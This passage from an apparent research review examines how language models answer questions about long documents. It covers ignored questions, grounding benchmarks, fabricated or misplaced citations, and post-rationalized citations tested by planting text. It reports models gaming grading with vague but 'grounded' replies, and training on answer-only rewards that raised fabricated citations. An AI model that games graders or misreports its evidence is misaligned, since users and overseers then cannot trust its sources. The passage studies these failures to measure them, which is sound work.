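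*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and blocked the answer from drawing directly on the question. When the question came after the image, the block reduced accuracy from 58.8% to 53.2%. When the question came first, the block made no difference, because the answer was drawing on the image rather than the question. This second result looks a little like a model describing its material instead of answering, though the experiment used images rather than documents and did not count descriptions.

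The DBRX results are a problem for this explanation. In the prompt that Leng and colleagues used for the Google searches, the question came before the passages, so DBRX had access to it while processing them, but it still summarised. The thousands of tokens between the question and the reply may have made summarising more likely. However, the researchers didn't run the same questions in both orders, so their results can't separate the effect of length from the effect of putting the question first.

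### What models learn in training

Training data contains many documents preceded or followed by summaries, such as scientific papers with abstracts and reports with executive summaries. Developers also train models on requests to summarise. A model might therefore treat a long document as a cue for a summary, especially if the question is short and far from where the response begins.

This is plausible but seems untested. A proper test would train similar models on data with different proportions of summaries and compare how often they ignored questions. Databricks suggests a related cause, a shortage of training examples in which a model has to follow an instruction about a long text. It cites *LongAlign* (Bai et al., 2024), which found that more such examples improved performance on long tasks, and that variety in the examples helped models follow instructions. This explanation fits the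 DBRX results well, because DBRX usually answered the question when the prompt was short.

Developers can also check training examples for ignored questions. In *LongForge* (2026), a model writes questions that need evidence from several places in a document, then answers them. A checker lists anything the question asked for that the answer lacks ("unanswered") and any claim that doesn't follow from the document ("unsupported"). The model then has to write a new answer that fixes both kinds of problem.

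### FACTS Grounding

The remaining explanation is that grading rewards faithful summaries, which can score well for being supported by the document without answering the question. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark with a separate check to prevent this.

The benchmark has 1,719 human-written prompts, of which 860 are public. Each prompt contains a document from finance, technology, retail, medicine or law, a request that needs a fairly long reply, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and go up to 32,000. The requests include answering questions, summarizing and rewriting, but the prompt writers avoided tasks that need expert knowledge or complex reasoning.

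Three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judge whether each reply is grounded, meaning that the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A judge marks a reply inaccurate if any such claim is ungrounded. The score before disqualification is the percentage of replies that a judge marks accurate, averaged over the three judges.

The same three models then check whether the reply deals with the request. Each judge lists the instructions in the request, ranks them by importance, and compares the reply and a baseline reply against each one. It ends with a verdict of no issues, minor issues or major issues. A reply is ineligible only if all three judges find major issues. An ineligible reply counts as inaccurate however well grounded it is:

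final score = average over the judges of (replies that are grounded and eligible ÷ all replies)

Jacovi and colleagues give three examples of replies that are grounded but ineligible. In the first, the question was about the main reasons a company's revenue had fallen in the third quarter, and the reply was that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." In the second, a question about the causes of the Great Depression got only the reply that it was a difficult time with many causes and effects. In the third, the question was about the advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, and the reply was that it was renewable and clean but had some challenges. All three replies are vague and one sentence long, unlike DBRX's detailed description of the goalscorers.

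Disqualification lowered every model's score slightly, and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

| Model | Before disqualification | After disqualification | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8 | 82.9 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6 | 83.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7 | 80.0 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2 | 79.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 78.8 | 1.0 |
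| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3 | 74.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2 | 71.0 | 1.2 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 62.5 | 62.0 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 62.1 | 61.7 | 0.4 |

The last column is an imperfect measure of how often models ignored the question. It leaves out replies that ignored the request and also contained an ungrounded claim, because those had already scored zero. This matters most for the o1 models, which had lost almost 40 points on grounding. The column also counts any major failure to follow the request, including the requested format, and some of the requests were for summaries.

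The eligibility judges were also weak. On 450 replies with human labels, Claude missed 63% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. Because all three have to agree, the panel can catch at most the 19% or so that GPT-4o catches alone. The judges also flagged some good replies, but the panel flagged at most about 5% of them.

Suppose 10% of a model's replies were grounded but ignored the request. If the panel disqualified 19% of these and wrongly disqualified no others, the score would fall by 1.9 points. If no reply ignored the request but the panel wrongly disqualified 2% of the grounded ones, the score would fall by about the same amount. A reader therefore can't tell from a two-point fall whether the problem is common or almost absent.

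The December 2025 version doesn't settle this either. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) combined the grounding test with three others, which cover questions about images, facts from memory and web search. They kept the grounding prompts but revised the judges' instructions for grounding and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which also check eligibility. They warn that a model can "hack" a grounding score by ignoring what the user wanted.

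Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on grounding with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and o3 36.2%. These are final scores, and without the scores before disqualification, a reader can't tell whether o3 did badly because it made ungrounded claims or because it failed to address requests. The judges also changed, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

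### Lack of ability or a bad incentive

The DBRX results look more like a failure of ability than a response to grading. With the same questions and grading, the model answered most questions at 8,000 tokens but failed to follow the instruction about half the time at 32,000. A general reward for safe summaries should have produced more of them in short prompts too. DBRX could follow the instruction in short prompts, so it probably hadn't learned to do so in long ones. Better training might fix that, and GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B didn't have the same habit on the same questions.

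The FACTS rule favours vague replies more than long summaries, because one ungrounded claim fails the whole reply. If each claim has a 2% chance of being ungrounded, independently of the others, a reply with five claims passes about 90% of the time and one with 20 claims only about 67%. The safest reply is something like "the company faced challenges". A long summary is safe only if restating the document is much less risky than drawing a conclusion from it, which may often be true.

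The eligibility check reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, because the first panel missed at least four in five of the ineligible replies in its own test. Neither FACTS paper provides evidence that a developer has trained a model on such a score, or that a model has learned to be vague because of it. For now, grading is only a possible explanation, while at least one measured case supports the explanation that models have trouble with long inputs.

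To separate the two explanations, a developer could train two copies of a model, grading one only on grounding and the other on both grounding and responsiveness. The developer would then ask both copies the same questions about documents of 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 tokens. If the incentive causes the problem, the first copy should ignore more questions than the second, even at 2,000 tokens. If models struggle with long inputs, both copies should do well on the short documents and get worse as the documents grow.

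## Correct answers whose evidence does not support them

A reply can answer the question correctly and still give the reader bad evidence. The right answer to whether the invented trial's report showed good tolerability was "no". Suppose a longer version of that report adds that some patients may need a lower dose, and quotes one investigator who thinks the dose was too high. Each reply in the table starts with the correct "No" but gives a faulty reason or citation.

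| Form | What follows the "No" | What the report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Invented quotation | The authors write that "long-term tolerability is unproven". | No such sentence |
| Real passage that says something else | Eighteen patients had severe side effects (citing the sentence on dropouts). | Eighteen patients left the drug group, for reasons it doesn't give |
| Missing qualifier | Patients need a lower dose. | Some patients may need a lower dose |
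| Opinion restated as fact | The dose was too high. | One investigator thinks so |
| True claim, wrong page | Eighteen patients left the drug group (page 2). | The dropouts are on page 4, and page 2 lists the hospitals |

If a reply puts an invented quotation in quotation marks, a text search will show that it isn't in the document. If a reply cites page 2 for a claim about dropouts, anyone who opens that page will see that it doesn't mention them. A missing "may" or a missing name is harder to notice, because the passage is real and on the right subject.

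### Invented quotations

Recent models rarely misquote when asked to quote. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) measured how often models backed clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a citation to 97.9% of its 658 claims, and essentially all of those quotations passed a check for exact wording. Gemini 3.8 Flash did the same for all 612 of its claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 94.5% of its 657.

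Older and smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 cited something for 62.9% of its claims, but only 50.1% of its claims had a quotation that passed, so about one in five of its cited claims had a faulty quotation. For GPT-4.1 mini, the share was more than one in four. Some of the faulty quotations may be copying errors rather than inventions.

A reply can pass this check and still be unsupported. For example, the reply about severe side effects would pass if it quoted the sentence on dropouts, even though that sentence doesn't support it.

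### Opinions that turn into facts

Quotation checks also miss whatever a model puts in its own words. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and NotebookLM (a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them) on the kind of document research a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked each tool five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to point-by-point details of particular court cases, and repeated each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents.

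Of the 40 replies, 12 contained at least one hallucination, meaning a statement the documents did not support. A few were invented quotations, and one was an acronym expanded wrongly. Most were interpretations, such as describing an article as written for a general audience or a court filing as intended for lawyers, when the documents gave no basis for either. The tools also left out who had made a claim. They presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a plain statement about TikTok's dangers, and used phrases like "is seen as" without saying who saw it that way. In one of the worst cases, ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned.

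For a journalist, omitting the speaker's name is a serious error even if the claim is true, because the reader can no longer judge whether the speaker is trustworthy. Omitting the source is also a serious error for a lawyer who needs to know whether a sentence in a judgment is the court's finding or one side's argument.

The rates are much less reliable than the examples. One author labelled every reply, no second person checked the labels, and all the documents were about one subject. ChatGPT and Gemini each had hallucinations in 40% of replies and NotebookLM in 13%, but the 13% is 2 replies out of 15. The paper's counts are also inconsistent. According to the methods section, ChatGPT gave 10 replies, because it accepted no more than 100 documents, and Gemini gave 15. The results section lists hallucinations in 6 of 15 replies for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. The two tools were probably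 swapped in the results, since the totals elsewhere in the paper fit the methods section better, but the rate is 40% for both either way.

A model may also misreport a document because the document conflicts with what the model has learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model accurately reported about 99% of documents whose claims matched what it had learned, but only 66.7% of those whose claims conflicted with it. These documents were written in an institutional style. When the prompt asked the model to reason first, only 10.3% of its replies about the conflicting documents were faithful, and it often treated the source as a parody or a thought experiment. The commercial assistants that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always repeated false sentences, but those sentences were about matters like who directed an obscure film. A model may repeat such sentences more readily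 than a claim in an official-looking document that it treats as wrong or dangerous.

### How far a claim can drift from its source

A simple choice between "supported" and "unsupported" treats a missing "may" and a complete invention in the same way. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used a scale with five levels:

| Level | Name | Relation between the claim and the cited source |
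|---|---|---|
| 5 | Supported | The source contains the claim |
| 4 | Amplified | The source contains a weaker or narrower claim |
| 3 | Contradicted | The source argues the opposite |
| 2 | Misattributed | The source has related content, but the claim comes from another part or context |
| 1 | Fabricated | The source doesn't contain the claim at all |

They applied it to web search rather than to documents that a user supplies. Ten models from five companies answered 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, in March and April 2026. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could, which left 761,495 citations for GPT-4o mini to grade. On a sample of 200, its label matched the majority label of three human annotators 90.5% of the time.

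By this measure, 30.6% of citations failed. Only the two lowest levels counted as failures, because in those cases a reader who opens the page can't find the claim there. A citation therefore passes even if it drops a qualifier or the page argues the opposite. Many readers would consider the latter worse than a citation to an irrelevant page. Counting these citations as passes made little difference to the total, because most citations were either fully supported or fully fabricated.

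"Fabricated" is a strong word for some of these cases, because it means only that the claim is missing from the cited page. The claim may still be true or appear on another page the model had read. The software also kept only the first 50,000 characters of each page, so a claim taken from the end of a long document would look fabricated.

The differences between companies are even harder to interpret. The failure rate was 12.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42.3% for GPT-5, but some of GPT-5's higher rate may come from how the researchers identified the cited text. Anthropic's and Google's systems return it as a marked block, while for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity the researchers took the two sentences before each citation marker. If the marker belonged only to the second sentence, including the first could make a good citation look bad.

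In one of their cases, all ten models reached the same conclusion about vitamin A in fish oil, but the quality of their evidence varied widely. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, and none of their citations failed. Perplexity's and Google's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of their citations failed.

Even a low failure rate can affect most replies when each reply has many citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on 13.1% of its citations, but it gave almost 13 per reply, and 62.9% of its replies contained at least one failure. A reader who checks two or three citations and finds them sound can easily miss a bad one.

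These rates don't apply to questions about a lease or a trial report, where the model doesn't have to choose its sources from the whole web. A law firm testing a product could still use the scale as it is, perhaps also counting "contradicted" as a failure.

### Right answers with citations to the wrong place

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tests citations in supplied documents. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs (451 in English and 260 in Chinese), which average 40.6 pages and include academic papers, financial reports, legal texts and magazines. About half the questions concern one document. The rest come with several documents, and nearly half of those questions have evidence spread over more than one.

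A model has to answer the question and give the page number and box coordinates of each piece of evidence. Each box should enclose one complete element, such as a paragraph, table or figure. A product can then highlight the evidence on the page for the user.

Scoring such citations requires knowing which page elements matter. Software first divided every page into elements and recorded their positions. A model then searched the documents for related facts and collected them into packages of evidence, and another step turned each package into a question and answer. The researchers dropped any question that a strong model failed to answer from the package alone, and any that a model could answer without the document.

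To find the essential evidence, they hid one element at a time and asked the question again. If the model could no longer answer correctly, they labelled the hidden element as crucial. Suppose a package contains a table of hourly rates, a sentence saying that a contract can run for five extra years, and a note about invoices. The model fails when either the table or the sentence is hidden, so both are crucial, but it still answers correctly without the note, which is therefore supplementary. They excluded questions with no crucial element from the benchmark. Experts who reviewed 200 examples rated the evidence 4.91 out of 5 on average.

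This procedure has a weakness when a document repeats information. If the same rates appear in two tables, hiding either one leaves the other, so neither counts as crucial. If the second table isn't in the package, a model that cites it may lose credit for a valid citation. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in another long-document benchmark, using the citations of 91 systems to find valid but unlabelled copies of the evidence.

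Ma and colleagues partly avoid the problem by accepting a citation in either of two ways. They use three measures:

- The answer grade, from 0 to 5, is a model judge's rating of how well the answer matches the reference.
- The relevance grade, also from 0 to 5, is the judge's rating of how well the cited regions support the answer.
- Recall is the share of crucial elements that the model boxed. A box counts if the area it shares with the element is at least half of the total area that the two cover together.

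A reply earns credit under the strict rule only if

answer grade ≥ 4, and (relevance grade ≥ 4 or recall ≥ 0.6)

A citation to an unlabelled copy of the table can therefore still earn credit through the relevance grade. The strict score is the percentage of replies that meet the rule.

| Model | Answer score, 0 to 100 | Strict score, % | Crucial pages cited, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 | 87.9 |
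| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 84.5 | 65.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 47.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 49.9 |

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus gave answers of almost the same quality, but their strict scores were 59.0, 76.0 and 17.5.

The answer score is the average grade multiplied by 20, not the percentage of correct answers, so the 28-point difference between the two columns for GPT-5.4 does not mean that 28% of its replies were correct answers with bad citations. A model would score 80 if every answer got a 4, in which case all the answers would meet the rule, or if four-fifths got a 5 and the rest got a 0, in which case only 80% would.

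The average grade sets some limits on how common this failure is, assuming that the judge gave whole-number grades. GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.36, so at least 68% of its answers must have got a 4 or 5, since the rest got 3 at most. Its strict score was 59.0, so between 9% and 41% of its replies had an acceptable answer but failed on the citation. The same calculation gives at least 47% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Its citation problem is therefore very large even at the minimum, while GPT-5.4's could be moderate or large.

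### Wrong evidence or a badly drawn box

To check whether low strict scores simply reflected poorly drawn boxes, Ma and colleagues sorted the failed replies into four groups: a wrong answer, a wrong page, the wrong element on the right page, and a box that found a crucial element but had imprecise edges. Imprecise edges accounted for only 1.0% to 5.0% of failures, depending on the model. Wrong pages and wrong elements together accounted for 34.8% to 51.7%, and wrong answers for most of the rest.

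If GPT-5.4 falls within that range, it gave an acceptable answer but cited the wrong page or element in roughly 14% to 21% of all its replies. This is probably the best estimate possible from the published numbers.

The breakdown may still count some badly placed boxes as wrong choices of evidence. A box counts as imprecise only if it overlaps a crucial element, so if a model picks the right paragraph but places its box a few centimetres too low, the reply goes into the "wrong element" group. In one example, Qwen3-VL-235B answered correctly, but its boxes enclosed blank or incomplete regions. The model is unlikely to have chosen a blank part of the page as its evidence. The "wrong page" group also includes replies with no box at all, which are missing citations rather than wrong ones.

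Image quality also affected the scores. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, but its strict score fell from 22.5 to 11.8. Most open models received smaller images, while Gemini models received the original PDFs and GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus received full-resolution page images. Some of the gap between open and commercial models therefore comes from this difference in input.

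That doesn't explain the result for Qwen3.6-Plus, which had full-resolution images and still cited only half of the crucial pages. In *DocScope*, the test by Feng and colleagues described earlier, the same model listed 85% of the pages that annotators had marked. The two tests used different documents and questions, and they also set different tasks. *DocScope* asked for a list of pages before the answer, while *CiteVQA* asked for page numbers and coordinates inside the answer. The model may be better at finding evidence than its strict score suggests, but have trouble reporting it in the format *CiteVQA* requires.

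In one example, a user asked what the hourly rates for a technical lead and a programmer would be if a contract ran for all five optional years. GPT-5.4 gave all ten rates correctly, starting at $170 for the technical lead, and named the right table in its text. But the box it drew as evidence enclosed a different price table, with a first-year rate of $145. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same rates and boxed the right table.

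GPT-5.4 almost certainly read the correct table, because it could hardly have guessed ten rates. Only its citation was wrong. A user who clicked on the citation would see $145 and might well change a correct figure. The strict score is best understood as measuring whether a user can check the answer, not whether the cited passage led the model to it.

### How a false claim keeps its citation

Some products divide a task among several agents, which are models that each do one part and pass on the result. In a typical research tool, a searcher summarises web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator turns the notes into a report. The orchestrator may therefore include a claim without ever having read the original page.

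Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced claims back through three open-source tools of this kind. For each sentence, they checked whether the agent's inputs supported it and whether the agent had carried over the right citations. If the sentence passed, they repeated the checks on the agent that had supplied the information, until they found the error or reached the original source.

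In one chain, a searcher summarised articles about a new US Space Force office for operations between the Earth and the Moon, and added that the office would share tracking data with NASA and other organisations. None of the articles mentioned this. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached links to the articles. The orchestrator wrote that public reporting indicated plans to put the data into shared databases, and kept the links. Both later agents were faithful to what they had received, but the reader got an invented claim with citations to real articles about the office.

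Rewording can make an invention harder to spot. In another chain, a researcher made up a procedure for scheduling changes to a Google computing service, including commands that don't appear in the documentation it cited. The orchestrator reduced this to a vague recommendation to set scheduled limits, with the same citation. A user who tried the made-up commands would soon get an error, but the vague recommendation includes no commands to test.

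In the third chain, a researcher reported how much large pension funds invest in infrastructure. The figures were real and came from several documents, but the researcher cited only an OECD survey that didn't contain them. The orchestrator copied both the figures and the citation.

Most errors in the final reports, though, started with the orchestrator rather than being passed up to it. In Nvidia's tool AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of them. About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. In TrajectoryKit, which runs a small open model at every stage, 95% of the errors were hallucinations, often a precise statistic attached to a source that didn't contain it.

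Summaries of a single page were much more reliable than summaries of several pages. The error rate was 0.9% in one tool's single-page summaries and 14.9% in another's, but 62.0% in AI-Q's summaries of several search results. Different models wrote these summaries, so the number of pages may not explain the whole difference.

The rates come from only 20 research questions, and an automatic judge assigned the labels. The judge agreed with human annotators 76% of the time on 50 sentences. The chains are more convincing than the rates because anyone can follow them from the page to the report.

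Hirsch and colleagues also gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets in place of the researcher's notes. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The gain in recall is about as large as the measurement uncertainty, so it may be partly due to chance. The lesson for a document tool is to pass the original wording along with any summary, so that the model writing the answer can check the summary against it.

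### Rewarding only the final answer

Training may be one reason models answer well but cite badly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The simplest score for question answering is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a medical question and gets six right, but only two of the six have citations that support their claims. All six get the same reward, so training does not directly favour the two with good citations.

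The citations could get worse if answering from memory is easier than working from the evidence, because a model can answer first, add a citation afterwards and still receive the full reward.

Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, tested this with a model of 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The model searches medical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and research abstracts, then writes a list of cited claims and an answer. The researchers first trained it on good examples, then continued with one of two rewards. The first counted only the final answer. The second gave credit for a correct answer only if every claim also had a citation that supported it:

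reward for the answer = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) × (1 if every claim passes the citation check, otherwise 0)

An entailment model did the checking during training. This second reward also favoured stronger support and relevant searches, and penalised unnecessary searches.

| Training | Accuracy, % | Fabrication rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples only | 69.6 | 16.5 |
| Then rewarded for the final answer | 74.6 | 31.8 |
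| Then rewarded only if the citations also passed | 75.1 | 4.7 |

Rewarding only the answer raised accuracy by 5 points but nearly doubled the fabrication rate. The second reward cut fabrication to less than a third of its original level without lowering accuracy. Most of that reduction came from checking the citations, since a version that kept the reward's terms for searching but didn't reward supported claims still had a fabrication rate of 28.5%.

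The 31.8% fabrication rate counts uncited claims as well as claims whose citations don't support them, so it isn't the share of claims the model made up. Because the training rewarded almost exactly what the test measured, Chen and colleagues used a different model, GPT-5.5, as the judge for the final test, and physicians who reviewed a sample largely agreed with it. When the researchers replaced the retrieved evidence with irrelevant text, accuracy fell by 17 points for the model trained with the citation check but by only 5 points for the one rewarded for answers alone, which suggests that the second model was answering mostly from memory.

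A developer who checked only the average quality score would have missed the decline in factual support. The researchers had GPT-5.5 rate the replies out of 5 for correctness, relevance, factual support, consistency and overclaiming. After training on answers alone, the average of the five ratings rose from 3.42 to 3.65, but factual support fell from 3.25 to 2.82.

Much larger models can also give good answers that the passages they cite do not fully support. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with a system that adds correction steps, on questions about scientific literature. GPT-5.5 generally had the best answer scores, but it scored 0.417 out of 1 for faithfulness to the cited passages, compared with 0.758 for the system with correction steps. The researchers concluded that the two large models answered mostly from what they already knew when the retrieved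 text was noisy.

This fits the explanation from training but doesn't confirm it, because the comparison didn't vary how the models were trained. The correction steps may not explain the other system's higher score either, since they didn't improve citation faithfulness by a statistically significant amount. To find out whether rewards cause the problem in large models, a developer would have to repeat the *MedAgent-R1* comparison on a large model, changing only whether the reward includes a citation check.

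## Stated reasoning that did not produce the answer

A citation can fully support an answer and still mislead the reader about where the answer came from. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany and supplies a passage that gives the answer as Berlin. The model has almost certainly memorised this fact, so it may answer from memory and cite the passage only because it matches its answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. By their definition, a citation is faithful only if it meets three conditions:

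- The cited passage exists among the texts the model received.
- The passage supports the claim.
- The passage influenced the claim.

Checking whether a stated reason or cited source influenced an answer (its causal faithfulness) usually takes an experiment. No experiment is needed when software writes the answer first and searches for sources afterwards, because those sources can't have influenced the answer, however well they support it.

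### Removing, altering and planting text

The usual way to test for this is to change the document, ask the same question again and compare the replies. Suppose a model gives the good answer about the invented trial, "No", and cites the sentence reporting that 18 patients left the drug group and 4 left the placebo group.

| Change to the report | New reply | What this suggests | What else could explain it |
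|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence on dropouts | "Yes" | The sentence influenced the verdict | Chance, if replies vary from run to run |
| Delete the sentence on dropouts | Still "No" | The model didn't need the sentence | Another passage gives the same numbers |
| Change 18 dropouts to 4 | Reports 4 dropouts | The number came from the sentence | Little, but the verdict may have another cause |
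| Change 18 dropouts to 4 | Still reports 18 | The number came from somewhere else | A table in the report still says 18 |
| Add "18 patients left the drug group" to the list of hospitals | Cites the list of hospitals | The model picks citations by matching words | The list now does contain the claim |

Removing a sentence tells a tester least when the report states the same fact elsewhere. If a table also lists the 18 dropouts, the model may give the same answer after the tester deletes the sentence, even if it used that sentence the first time, because it can get the number from the table. Deleting both shows whether the answer depends on the dropout figures, but not which copy the model originally used. Ma and colleagues hid page elements to label crucial evidence, and their procedure has the same weakness.

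An alteration has to change every passage that states or implies the fact. If the altered sentence reports 4 dropouts from the drug group but another passage says that 42 of the 60 patients finished, the model can still work out the original figure of 18.

The tester also has to check the verdict separately from the number. With 4 dropouts in each group, 56 of the 60 patients on the drug finished the trial, so "mild" covers nearly all of them and "No" is much harder to justify. If the model still answers "No" and cites the dropouts, the dropouts probably didn't produce its first verdict either. The model may tend to answer "No" about small trials.

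### Citations that follow a planted phrase

Wallat and colleagues ran the planting test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite its sources. The model answered questions from real users, with five Wikipedia passages supplied for each question. The researchers then took a short cited statement from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage and asked the question again.

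The new reply repeated the old statement in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the planted passage 12% of the time if it was random (116 of 936), 57% if it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That figure measures how often a few planted words attracted a citation, not the share of the model's ordinary citations that had no influence on its answers.

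Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a control without the planted words. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, although the article was still in the prompt.

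This happened for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. The control rate was zero because deleting the planted words restored the original prompt and the software always picked the most likely token.

The control matters most when the statement is planted in a passage that the model already cites for another sentence. If every citation of that passage counts as a failure, the failure rate is 100% even with nothing planted. Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations for the planted statement, so their 55% figure may not have this problem.

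The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the gap between 57% and 15%. One likely cause is that Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so their model had to drop the real source to cite the planted one, while Command R+ could cite both.

A moved citation may also have a more innocent explanation. The passage does contain the words once the tester has planted them, so a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but didn't check by hand how often it applies. The explanation is weak in the Joker case, because the planted words end before naming the role.

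Evidence from inside a model gives some support to the less charitable reading. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) identified the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that produce its citations and found that they rely heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the same name appears in the answer and the passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. Two followed planted phrases about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often on the web questions. The study was large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so this training probably didn't improve citations by that much. Chen and colleagues saw more unsupported claims under a similar reward, but that is a different measure from how often a planted phrase attracts a citation.

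Planting is a test of how a model picks its citations. It can't show whether the answer itself came from the document or from memory, because the model would name Heath Ledger either way.

### Answers that ignore an altered fact

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models answered from the passages they were given or from memory. They gave six small open models questions, each with five Wikipedia passages, and looked for a date or other number that appeared in both the reply and the passages. They then replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that reported the false number had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had answered from memory. They discarded replies that contained neither number.

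In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as a date for the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote that the empire began in 1037 and cited two of those passages. In another case, the altered passages dated the first iPhone to 1967 and the model repeated that date, so its answer was faithful by this test even though it was obviously wrong.

The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% in the largest, with 14 billion parameters. It was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, so size isn't the only factor. The four larger models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to claims from the passages, so readers can't use the presence of a citation to tell the two apart.

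These rates depend heavily on how the researchers altered the text. At first they left the titles unchanged, so a passage might say 2029 under the heading "2016 Summer Olympics". Fixing this mismatch cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%, so much of the apparent reliance on memory had come from the original fact remaining in the title.

Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years away. So the test partly measures how often a model rejects an implausible date, which can be good judgement.

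In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the false date but questioned it. For example, it wrote that the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, then warned that the source might contain an error. Abbas and colleagues count this as using the passage. For most readers, it is probably the best reply available.

They also found that entailment models were no better than chance at identifying which claims came from memory. They attribute this to the answering model picking a passage that agrees with what it remembers, so a support check is bound to pass. That is right for ordinary documents, but the altered passages in this experiment contradicted the remembered claims, as a person comparing the dates would have seen. The result is therefore more a measure of how poorly these checkers notice a changed number.

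A model may follow the passages it is given even when it could answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

All six models are small and old by late 2026 standards. The best comparison for current assistants is Jeripity Venkata's test. The assistants in that test almost always repeated a false sentence from the prompt, but the prompts were far shorter than five passages.

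### Removing one document at a time

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, built a system that uses removal. It gives a model with 3 billion parameters ten documents, then removes each in turn and measures how far the reply changes:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the words of the answer) + 0.2 × (change in the list of citations)

Both changes range from 0 to 1. On 7,405 questions, the model answered 53.5% correctly and scored 71.6% for citing documents with the right titles. The researchers switched off the removal test for the full run to save computing time, so these figures don't measure influence.

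The evidence about influence comes from a single example. The model was asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It correctly said yes and cited the right two documents. According to the removal test, only one of those two strongly influenced the answer, but so did seven documents the model hadn't cited. Faizan and Alharthi suggest that passages about other American film-makers may have reinforced the answer.

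The scores don't support much of a conclusion. The system sets the threshold for "influential" at the median score for each question, so it always labels about half the documents influential. The average score in this example was 0.97 out of 1, so even the "weak" documents scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document apparently led the model to reword most of its reply. A test that compared only the yes-or-no verdicts would be easier to interpret.

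### Explanations written for a passage

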